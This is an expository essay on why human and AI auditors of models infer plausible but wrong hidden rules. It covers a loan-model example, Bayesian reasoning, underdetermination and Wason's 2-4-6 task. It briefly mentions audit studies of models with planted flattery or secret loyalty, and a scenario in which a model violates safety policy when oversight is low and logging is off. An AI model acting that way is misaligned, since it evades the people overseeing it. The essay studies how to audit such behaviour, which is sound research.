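# How plausibility priors lead human and AI auditors to infer the wrong hidden rule

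## Hidden rules, auditors and plausible explanations

People audit AI models to find out what the models do and why. An audit can fail in a way that is hard to notice when the auditor reports a rule that makes sense for the domain and fits most of the evidence but isn't the rule the model follows.

Suppose a bank's model approves every loan applicant who has lived at their current address for at least three years and rejects everyone else, regardless of income. An auditor studies the decisions and reports that the model approves applicants with incomes of at least 40,000. The two rules agree on 90% of the applications in the bank's records because the applicants with good incomes are mostly the ones who have stayed at the same address.

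Even a careful auditor could make this mistake, because people expect lenders to consider income and the record mostly fits that rule. If the auditor checks ten applications drawn at random from the file, the chance that the income rule gets all ten right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With twenty applications, it is still 12%. An auditor who finds an exception or two can attribute them to a second factor, such as existing debts, and still believe the income rule.

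The mistake harms the applicants on whom the rules differ. The auditor's rule cannot explain why someone who earns 55,000 and moved last year is refused, while someone who earns 28,000 and has spent twelve years in the same flat gets a loan. Worse, an applicant who hears that the bank lends on income may move to another city for a better-paid job, which hurts their chances because the bank actually lends on time at the current address.

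The three-year rule is the model's hidden rule, meaning the relation between inputs and outputs that the model follows and that nobody has told the auditor about. A rule can be hidden in this sense even if nobody concealed it.

### What an auditor can see

A human or AI auditor has up to three kinds of evidence: the model's outputs, explanations, and internals.

Outputs are the easiest evidence to get. The auditor sends in an application, real or invented, and notes the decision. Evaluators call this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the auditor is GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which looks for flaws that the researchers planted in medical prediction models. Its only tool runs code and returns the audited model's score for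 whatever invented patients it sends. With the same access, the loan auditor could refute the income rule with a single well-chosen application, but they might not think to send it. As *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out, sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so the results depend on how the evaluators query the model.

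A language model can also explain itself, either when the auditor asks or in a chain of thought, the written reasoning many models produce before answering. This explanation is itself an output, and it can be only loosely connected to the decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer yes or no according to a rule over ten named fields, and trained some of them to add a reason. In one group, the models gave the true rule as their reason. In another, they confidently cited fields that had nothing to do with the decision. Models in both groups had to follow their rule with at least 95% accuracy.

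Auditors can also examine a model's internals, which include the weights set by training and the activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output. Full access to these is called white-box access, and partial access is called grey-box. Auditors use tools to interpret the numbers, and the better practice is to check each interpretation by intervening on the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a standard case in which researchers asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas, and swapped in one for California. The model answered "Sacramento". If the interpretation had been wrong, the swap would probably have exposed it. Some newer tools skip this check and describe activations in English sentences. Developers train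 them so that a second network can rebuild the activation from the sentence, but Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can pass that test by identifying the activation while misdescribing what it does. Even an auditor with full access may therefore be relying on descriptions that nobody has checked.

Increasingly, the auditor is an investigator agent, a language model given tools and instructions to audit another model on its own. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Haiku 4.5 and used it to audit 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers had trained these behaviours in deliberately so that they could mark the agent's answers. The agent can chat with its target and rewrite the target's standing instructions. In most set-ups it also has one further tool, such as one that forces the opening words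 of a reply or one that reads activations. After producing 25,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), it must commit to ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. This marking is generous, because an agent auditing the loan model would pass even if it listed income first and length of residence ninth.

### Natural and arbitrary rules

A rule is natural if someone who knows the domain would expect it, and arbitrary if knowledge of the domain gives no reason to expect it. The income rule is extremely natural.

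The residence rule is less clearly arbitrary than it looks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes a sample refusal letter in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The letter's list of reasons for a lender to tick includes "Length of residence" along with insufficient income, so time at an address is ordinary as one factor among several. But hardly anyone would expect a lender to look at nothing else, and in that sense the loan model's rule is arbitrary. Whether a rule seems natural or arbitrary is a matter of degree and depends on what the auditor knows.

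An auditor who favours income before opening the file has a plausibility prior, which is the weight a candidate rule gets before any evidence because it makes sense for the domain. Some such weight is unavoidable, and Bayes' rule describes how the auditor should revise it as evidence comes in. A plausibility prior differs from confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or interpreting evidence in favour of what one already believes, so an auditor could choose every test perfectly and still start with far too much weight on income.

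An arbitrary rule can be simple, as some of the models in *Pando* show. Zhong and colleagues drew their rules at random. They picked between one and four of the ten fields, built a decision tree on them, and sampled a yes or a no for the end of each branch, subject to a rough overall balance. In one scenario the model decides whether to buy a car, and a draw of a single field could produce a model that buys on colour alone. That rule is very simple, but knowing about cars would not help anyone guess it. Complicated rules can also be natural, such as a mortgage policy with forty conditions on income, debt and employment.

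Whether a rule is arbitrary is separate from whether it is harmful. The colour rule is arbitrary but hurts nobody. In another *Pando* scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. Zhong and colleagues illustrate it with a model that does so when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. This rule is harmful, but most of it is what an auditor worried about deceptive AI would guess first. Such an auditor can make the same mistake as the loan auditor by reporting the harmful rule when the model actually decides by the number of turns in the conversation.

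### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for the problem with the income rule. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg credit two earlier papers for the distinction. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), Herman separated "descriptive" from "persuasive" explanations. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote of "plausible or faithful explanations" in a dispute over whether attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, explain its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg added the demand that researchers say whether they are measuring plausibility or faithfulness, and measure the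 two separately.

By these definitions, the income rule is plausible but unfaithful. "Three years at the same address" is faithful, but a loan officer may well react at first by asking where the auditor made a mistake. Plausibility overlaps with naturalness, but naturalness is a property of the rule, while plausibility is a reader's judgment of an explanation. Fluent prose or a confident tone can make an explanation more plausible.

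Jacovi and Goldberg's best argument is that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. So researchers who ask people to rate explanations are measuring plausibility, even if they call it something else. Scoring explanations against human-supplied answers has a similar defect, because those answers reflect human beliefs about what the model should do. Experience would very likely lead a panel of loan officers to mistakenly rate the income rule above the residence rule.

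An explanation that helps its users may also be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is incorrect. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, but they learn nothing true about how the model works. Herman had already described the mechanism behind the loan auditor's error. People trust models that match their expectations, so when those expectations are wrong, an evaluation based on users' reactions can give an explanation a higher score for sharing the mistake.

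This matters most where somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it. US credit regulation requires faithful explanations. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A bank that relied in good faith on the auditor's finding and gave refused applicants "insufficient income" as the reason would be breaking that requirement.

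Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. They argue that training on human text and human feedback makes models good at producing explanations that sound right, but does not guarantee that these explanations match the computation behind the answer.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures instead. Researchers have not agreed on such a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe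 the model's reasoning directly, and the proxies they use rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### What counts as the wrong rule

There is a firmer criterion for rules about behaviour. Let f(x) be the model's decision on application x, and g(x) the decision that the auditor's rule predicts. The auditor has the wrong rule if f(x) ≠ g(x) for some application x that the model could receive. Any such x is a discriminating test, and the applicant with 55,000 and a recent move is one example.

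In the example, f(x) = g(x) for 90% of the applications on file. That share depends as much on which applications are on file as on the rules. If the bank opens a branch in a town full of well-paid newcomers, agreement falls even though neither rule has changed.

A reworded rule is still correct if it predicts the same decisions as the original. "The model refuses anyone who moved in less than 36 months ago" does so, as does "the model approves adults with three years at their address", provided that only adults can apply. Rules that sound alike can also predict different decisions. "More than three years" differs from "at least three years" for someone who applies exactly three years after moving in, so it is strictly a wrong rule, though the error is too minor to worry about.

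Errors therefore need grading too. Zhong and colleagues score how often the auditor's rule predicts the model's decision on new inputs and, separately, whether the auditor has named the right fields. An auditor who reported "at least four years at the address" would have the right field and the wrong threshold. The income rule would score zero on fields but 90% on prediction, as long as the new applications resembled the old ones. An auditor can thus score well on prediction while being completely wrong about which fields the model uses. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests for this more directly by measuring whether an explanation helps a second agent predict if a particular edit to the prompt will change the model's behaviour. The equivalent for the loan model is to raise the applicant's income, leave the address alone, and see whether the decision changes.

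A hidden rule in this sense describes a model's decisions, not how the model computes them. The loan model might subtract one date from another, or it might compute an internal score of how settled a person is that crosses its threshold at three years. The three-year rule is correct in both cases. Zhong and colleagues likewise say they are not claiming that their models store the planted rules as decision trees.

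An explanation of how a system works can be false even when the description of what it does is true. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, gives an example involving its model Claude. Claude correctly adds 36 and 59, but when asked how, it gives the plausible but false explanation that it carries the 1, as children learn to do at school. The researchers looked inside the model and found that it uses parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out the last digit.

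More testing from outside may never correct that kind of error. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a plain chain, that have exactly the same input-output relationship at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording from a single internal unit can do so at odds of twenty to one in about 17 trials. Ordinary training can also produce networks that perform similarly but work differently inside. He and colleagues compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. Two of the runs reached 99% and 97% accuracy on the same task, but the answer depended on one attention head (a component that moves information between words) in the first and on five in the second.

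Examining a model's internals does not always narrow the possible explanations to one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network trained to compute "one or the other but not both". Many different parts of the network could each perform the whole computation, and each part had several valid interpretations.

These results complicate the meaning of "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The paired networks of He and colleagues are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions but reason differently. It is still true that an explanation that predicts different decisions from the model's cannot be faithful on those inputs. A wrong rule is therefore always unfaithful on some inputs, but even an explanation that states the right rule can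 misdescribe how the model applies it.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that anyone who claims to explain a decision should first name what they are explaining, whether that is a rule, a process or the information used. The paper is about language models that explain human choices, but the same requirement applies to auditors. An auditor who reports the three-year rule and adds that the model compares two dates has made two claims, and submitting more applications can test only the first.

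## How prior expectations choose among rules that fit the data

An auditor cannot deduce a model's rule from a thousand of its decisions, because other rules would have produced the same decisions.

If the bank's form had only ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 possible applications. A rule marks each one "approve" or "refuse", so there would be 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. After the auditor had seen decisions on 1,000 different applications, 24 would remain, and 2^24 rules, nearly 17 million, would still fit all the decisions seen.

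Many rules can fit the same data, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with the infinitely many curves that pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves but still leaves infinitely many. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the problem as inherent in finite evidence rather than a fault of method. Its example is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. If a probe detects positive and negative sentiment with 95% accuracy, that doesn't show that it has identified "the sentiment direction" in the network, because many other directions might score equally well.

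### Why an auditor needs a prior

To predict new decisions from past ones, auditors have to give some rules more weight than others before they look at the data. Of the 17 million rules that still fit in the ten-question example, exactly half approve any given unseen application. An auditor who treats all these rules as equally likely can therefore do no better than chance on the unseen cases, even after seeing almost 98% of all possible cases.

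The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in 1955 with his "new riddle of induction". A loan version would be the rule that the model decides by income until the end of this year and by shoe size after that. No sensible auditor would report this rule, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the file, because it fits every decision on file as well as the income rule does.

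A preference for simplicity eliminates the shoe-size rule, but it can't decide between the income rule and the residence rule, because each uses one field and one threshold. Knowledge about lending favours the income rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories with the same observable consequences can still differ in how well supported they are, for instance because only one of them follows from a broader theory that has other evidence behind it. The income rule has this kind of support, since lenders want to be repaid and people with higher incomes find it easier to repay. An auditor who starts out favouring income is therefore using evidence, but it is evidence about lenders in general and not about this model.

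### Two rules and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the auditor should move. For two rules, the simplest form uses odds:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the first rule is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the income rule over the residence rule, or 95% against 5% if there are no other candidates. Suppose also that clerks' typing errors make one recorded decision in ten wrong, at random.

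When both rules predict approval, the recorded decision is equally probable under either, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1, even after ten such applications. In 35% of cases, ten random draws include no application on which the two rules predict different decisions, so the auditor learns nothing about which of the two is right. The auditor may feel otherwise, because the same ten results could have ruled out several other ideas about debts or age.

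Suppose the auditor draws someone who earns 55,000 and moved last year, and the record shows a refusal. Under the residence rule, that record has a probability of 0.9. Under the income rule, the refusal would have to be a typing error, so the probability is 0.1. The record is therefore 9 times as likely under the residence rule, and the odds for the income rule fall from 19 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1. The income rule is still more probable, at 68%. A second, independent refusal of the same kind brings the odds to 19/81, or about 4.3 to 1 in favour of the residence rule. An auditor who started at 1,000 to 1 for the income rule would need four such refusals before the residence rule became more probable.

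After the first refusal, a rational auditor still believes the false rule and thinks it 68% likely that the clerk made a mistake. But if they decide that it was a mistake and cross the refusal out, the odds return to 19 to 1. They can then cross out the second refusal, and any number after it, for the same reason.

Data can favour one rule over another even when both fit. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the "number game", in which a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judges which others belong to the same concept. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit 2 and 8, but the range contains 50 even numbers and only seven powers of two (counting 1). If someone drew the examples at random from within the concept, this pair would be (50/7)², or about 51, times as probable under "powers of two". An auditor with a list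 of approved applicants could use the same reasoning. It doesn't apply when auditors pick the applications themselves, because their choices carry no information about the model's rule.

### The likeliest rule and the chance of an arbitrary one

Most audits have more than two candidate rules. Suppose the auditor gives the natural rule a probability of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 300 arbitrary rules, at 0.001 each. The records are now free of errors, and the natural rule and 60 of the arbitrary rules fit them. Together, the rules that fit had a prior probability of 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76. Dividing each rule's prior by that total gives the natural rule a probability of 0.92 and each remaining arbitrary rule 0.0013.

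If the true rule is one of those 60, the evidence has raised its probability from 0.0010 to 0.0013 and that of the false natural rule from 0.70 to 0.92. The auditor has become more confident in the wrong rule without making any error in reasoning.

Relying on a plausibility prior is still the right way to reason if the prior is accurate. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 700 follow the natural rule and 300 follow arbitrary ones. The natural rule fits the data for all 700 and, if coincidental fits are as common as before, for 60 of the 300. An auditor who reports the natural rule in those 760 cases is right in 700 of them, or 92%, and no other policy would do better on the same data. However, all 60 errors fall on models with arbitrary rules, which may be the ones that most needed an audit.

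The defence fails if the prior is inaccurate. With 300 natural models and 700 arbitrary ones, the natural rule would fit in 300 + 140 = 440 cases and be true in only 68% of them, but the auditor would still claim 92%.

The most likely single rule can also be a poor guide to whether the model follows an arbitrary rule. If a natural rule has a prior probability of 0.1 and 900 arbitrary rules have 0.001 each, the natural rule is a hundred times as likely as any rival, yet there is a 90% chance that the model follows an arbitrary rule. If the natural rule and a fifth of the arbitrary rules fit the data, the natural rule's probability rises to 36%, but the arbitrary rules together still have 64%. The auditor's best guess should then be the natural rule, even though the model probably follows an arbitrary one. An auditor who reports only the natural rule, without its probability, doesn't tell the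 client this.

People don't always commit to a single rule in this way. Bazigaran and Sohn compared players' answers in the number game with two calculations, one that averages the predictions of all the candidate rules, weighted by probability, and one that uses only the most probable rule. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, people's answers were 0.30 away from the average and 0.60 away from the single rule. The answers of GPT-o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, best matched a calculation with no prior, at 0.42. An AI auditor may therefore not weigh its expectations as a person would, though it would have far fewer expectations about a number game than about a loan file.

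### Rules that nobody thought of

These calculations all assume that the true rule is on the auditor's list. A rule missing from the list has, in effect, a prior of zero, and its probability stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. If the auditor never thinks of residence, seeing a thousand high earners refused will only lead them to the best rule they did consider.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) defines an "auditor prior" as the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect, given what she knows about the task, and assumes that the audited model belongs to this set. This assumption could easily be false for an arbitrary rule like the loan model's.

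Philosophers of science call this the bad lot objection. Bas van Fraassen raised it against inference to the best explanation, which means believing whichever available hypothesis would best explain the evidence. He objected that this hypothesis may be only the best of a bad lot. John Stuart Mill had the same worry in the nineteenth century. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he suggests that there are probably a thousand more hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them.

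Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, calls the problem underconsideration. It would disappear if scientists knew all the competing theories, whereas underdetermination would remain. He compares it to believing that Jones will win the Olympics when all one knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain. But Lipton thinks the objection fails, partly because scientists can compare a theory with its own negation. Auditors can do the same. Either the model decides on income alone or it doesn't, so a few refused high earners can show that the income rule is false, even to an auditor who has never thought of residence. The auditor then knows that the rule is still unknown, which is much better than reporting the wrong one. But this works only if the auditor's data include refused high earners.

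Lipton also argues that scientists use theories they already accept to rank new ones. The ranking can be reliable only if most of the accepted theories are roughly true. Scientists chose those theories through earlier rankings of the same kind, so they must be fairly good at thinking of true theories. This argument is persuasive for a mature science, but much less so for auditors of AI models, whose background knowledge is mostly about human lenders and who may never find out whether their earlier audits were right.

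Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, contrasts replies like these, which call the objection mistaken, with replies that concede it and revise the inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, gives the second kind of reply. In his revised version, people may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which tends to happen late in an inquiry. The loan auditor would benefit from following this requirement, because time at the address is a field on the form, which made the residence rule easily available from the start, however implausible it looked.

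### Four points where expectation acts

Bayes' rule can also serve as a description of where people go wrong. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, propose describing how people evaluate hypotheses by where they follow the rule and where they depart from it. For an auditor, expectation can act at four points:

1. which rules come to mind;
2. which tests the auditor runs;
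3. how the auditor reads the results;
4. which explanation the auditor accepts.

The loan auditor may never consider that the rule depends on residence. An auditor who does may still invent only realistic applicants, who tend to have both a good income and a long-standing address or neither. Every test then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't distinguish an income rule from a residence rule.

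An auditor can also explain away a result that should distinguish between rules. Every hypothesis needs background assumptions to make predictions, so when a prediction fails, the auditor can always blame an assumption instead of the hypothesis. This is sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was responsible, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. An auditor who attributes a high earner's refusal to undisclosed debts may likewise be right or wrong, and can find out only by checking for those debts.

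Prior expectations last come into play when an auditor decides whether to accept a rule. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) note that several simple stand-in models can match a black box on every observation and still have different internal logic. They choose among these models partly by usefulness, which includes compactness and ease of understanding, and state that these qualities have no bearing on truth. Choosing this way is reasonable for someone who wants a handy summary of past decisions, but a reader would be wrong to take that summary for the model's rule.

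Only some of this influence is legitimate. The starting odds of 19 to 1 already reflect everything the auditor knows about lending. If the same knowledge then leads them to dismiss refusals as typing errors and to ask for stronger proof of the residence rule than of the income rule, they are counting it more than once. Legitimate influence is not always easy to distinguish from double counting because, as Lipton points out, accepted theories affect how scientists describe their data.

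### The argument that audits often report the wrong rule

The case for thinking that this error is common has four premises:

1. The evidence in an audit leaves several rules open.
2. Auditors choose among those rules by plausibility.
3. The rules that models actually follow are often not the plausible ones.
4. The usual checks miss the difference.

If all four premises are true, audits often report the wrong rule. None of them is absurd. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a case similar to the first two premises about neural network research, arguing that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers' choices rest on "arbitrary inductive biases that are rarely validated". But the conclusion depends mostly on premise 3. In the example with 700 natural models in every 1,000, the other three premises could all be true and the auditor would still be right 92% of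 the time.

Read literally, premise 1 is trivially true of every audit, because the evidence never rules out the shoe-size rule. It matters only if the evidence leaves open rules that an auditor would want to tell apart. The obvious objection is that an auditor who can query the loan model is in a far better position than an astronomer, because the auditor can test invented applicants, while an astronomer can't move Mercury to see what happens.

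This reply is very strong for the loan model. If an auditor tests 29 random applications, there is a 95% chance that the two rules disagree on at least one. If the rules disagreed on only 1% of applications, it would take 299, and an AI auditor could still easily test that many. Choosing the queries works even better. An auditor who takes one approved applicant and changes each field in turn would discover that residence matters without having suspected it.

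How quickly queries narrow the candidates depends on which rules are possible. If every query could eliminate half of the remaining candidates, nine queries would be enough to pick one rule out of 301. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that roughly log₂ N queries suffice for N candidates if the learner can propose a whole rule and, when it is wrong, receive a case on which it fails. An auditor can normally only submit a case and see the decision, and then halving the candidates may be impossible. Angluin's example is a set of rules that each accept exactly one of 2^n cases. Each query may eliminate only one rule, so the worst case takes 2^n − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for a form with 20 yes-or-no fields. A model that behaves normally except on one secret combination of fields would be about as hard to catch.

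Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that when a platform can alter its answers and its model could fit any data, no auditing strategy beats random sampling for estimating properties such as whether two groups get approvals at the same rate. *XAudit* (2022) finds that auditors can need fewer queries when they see explanations along with decisions. In theory, the reduction varies enormously with the kind of explanation and the class of possible rules. In the experiments, every kind of explanation substantially cut the average number of queries, but the paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work.

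Even with access to a network's internals, many explanations can fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a tiny network that computes "one or the other but not both". The network has only four possible inputs, so its rule is not in doubt, but the paper reports 85 parts that could each do the whole job, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per part. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one. Larger versions of the network had more valid explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. These are toy networks, and it is unknown whether the problem is as severe in large language models.

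Premise 1 is true for an auditor who works from a bank's records or from a handful of queries. It is mostly false for an auditor who can freely query a model that takes a short form as input, unless the model has a rare trigger or the question is about mechanism. A language model takes free text, which has no short list of fields to vary, so premise 1 is often true for auditors of language models.

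Auditors can also infer a rule that the evidence already contradicts. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one into the other, and apply it to a new grid. For about half of the wrong answers, they found a short program that produced the same answer, and ran it on the examples the person had seen. Only 1.7% of these answers came from a rule that fitted every example. Another 20.9% came from rules that fitted some of the examples, and the rest from rules that fitted none. For two AI set-ups, the share that fitted every example was 3.0% and 6.7%. Puzzle writers choose examples that identify the rule, so the evidence in an audit file will probably fit more rules than these examples did.

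## Testing a guess only where it is expected to hold

Even when people can submit any input to a model, they tend to choose inputs that should satisfy the rule they already have in mind. This often works well, but in some situations no number of such tests could show them that the rule is wrong.

### The 2-4-6 task

In a classic demonstration, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down three more numbers with a reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether the numbers fitted the rule. He told students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

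The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 students got it right at their first announcement. Another 22 first announced a different rule, most often that the numbers increase by two, and one never announced anything. Ten of the 22 were right on their second attempt and five on a later one, so 21 students found the rule.

To see how the students had tested their ideas, Wason counted each triple as compatible or incompatible with the reasons the student had given so far. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. At the second announcement, the ratio was again higher for students who were now right (0.50) than for those who were wrong again (0.19), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

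The 22 also stopped early, after an average of 3.7 triples, compared with 8 for the successful six. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any incompatible triples. Eighteen announced a rule that included the reason they had given for their first triple.

Some students kept their rule even after Wason had rejected it. In 16 of 31 cases, the next triple a student tried still fitted the rule just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. After hearing that "ascending with regular steps" was wrong, one of them immediately proposed that the third number exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the first.

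### When a positive test can refute a guess

Psychologists usually classify this behaviour as confirmation bias. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for several ways of unintentionally treating evidence selectively. People may consider only one hypothesis, give extra weight to evidence that supports it, or pick tests that will come out "yes" if it is true. They do this even when they have no stake in the answer, as with Wason's students, who were trying to find a rule about numbers.

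It is hard to tell from a test alone whether the person who chose it was trying to confirm a guess or eliminate one. A student who tries 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to confirm "increasing by two" or trying to eliminate "even numbers". Nickerson recounts that Wetherick raised this objection in 1962. Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some people showed they understood falsification but many did not.

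Klayman and Ha (1987) made a more fundamental criticism in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They pointed out that choosing inputs that should satisfy one's guess, which they call the positive test strategy, is not the same as avoiding refutation. A positive test refutes the guess if the answer is "no", and whether that can happen depends on how the guess overlaps with the true rule. The table compares the guess "increasing by two" with five possible true rules. A negative test is an input that should fail if the guess is right.

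| True rule | The guess is | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | too narrow | never refutes it | can refute it (2, 4, 7 fits the rule) |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | can refute it (1, 3, 5 does not fit) | can refute it (4, 6, 2 fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | too broad | can refute it (1, 3, 5 does not fit) | never refutes it |
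| Decreasing numbers | entirely separate | always refutes it | can refute it (6, 4, 2 fits) |
| Increasing by two | correct | never refutes it | never refutes it |

Wason's task is the first row, and he designed it that way. A student could try 8, 10, 12 and then 100, 102, 104 all afternoon and get a "yes" every time. Someone with a guess that was too broad would have the opposite problem and could be misled by running only negative tests. (The fourth row cannot arise in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the guess and the rule.)

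Before knowing the true rule, nobody can know which row they are in. But Klayman and Ha show that it is often possible to make a sensible bet. Let t be the share of all cases that satisfy the true rule, h the share that satisfy the guess, and b the share that satisfy both. For cases drawn at random:

chance that a positive test refutes the guess = (h − b) / h

chance that a negative test refutes the guess = (t − b) / (1 − h)

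If the guess is about the right size, so that h = t, the numerators are equal, and positive tests are better whenever h is below one half. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor picks out 100 people as having it, 60 of them correctly. Examining someone the doctor picked reveals an error 40% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for someone the doctor didn't pick.

Most of the things people try to predict are rare, so positive testing is a good default. Even Wason's rule covers only about one triple in six. Positive tests can't refute the usual guess, "increasing by two", because every triple that fits it also fits the much broader rule. A random negative test would refute that guess about one time in six.

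The advice to "try to prove yourself wrong" is right. Following it means testing the cases where a guess is most likely to fail, whether you expect a yes or a no.

### Language models in the same game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wason's task for language models, with 16 new rules such as "all odd", "mixed signs" and "contains a prime". Each game opens with a triple that fits four of the rules, including the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 consists of odd numbers, has mixed signs, has its largest number in the middle and contains a multiple of 3. For 45 rounds, the model alternates between stating a guess and testing a triple. It is told whether each triple fits the hidden rule, but never whether a guess is right.

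A model succeeds if it names the hidden rule at any point, even if it names the rule in round 12 and abandons it in round 13. This is generous, because an auditor has to know which answer to hand in.

The researchers tested eight models in eleven set-ups, which they count as eleven models. Three of the models ran both with and without a chain of thought (which the researchers call thinking mode). Each set-up played 80 games with a plain prompt and 80 with each of two prompts meant to improve testing. The table gives the share of games solved and, in brackets, the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.

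| Set-up | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |
| **With thinking mode** | | | |
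| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

With the plain prompt, every set-up ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The ratios are not directly comparable with Wason's, because Jhaveri and colleagues compare each triple only with the model's latest guess. GPT-4o never used its tests to get from a wrong guess to the right rule. It solved nine games, all with its first guess, and failed to find the rule within 45 rounds in the other 71.

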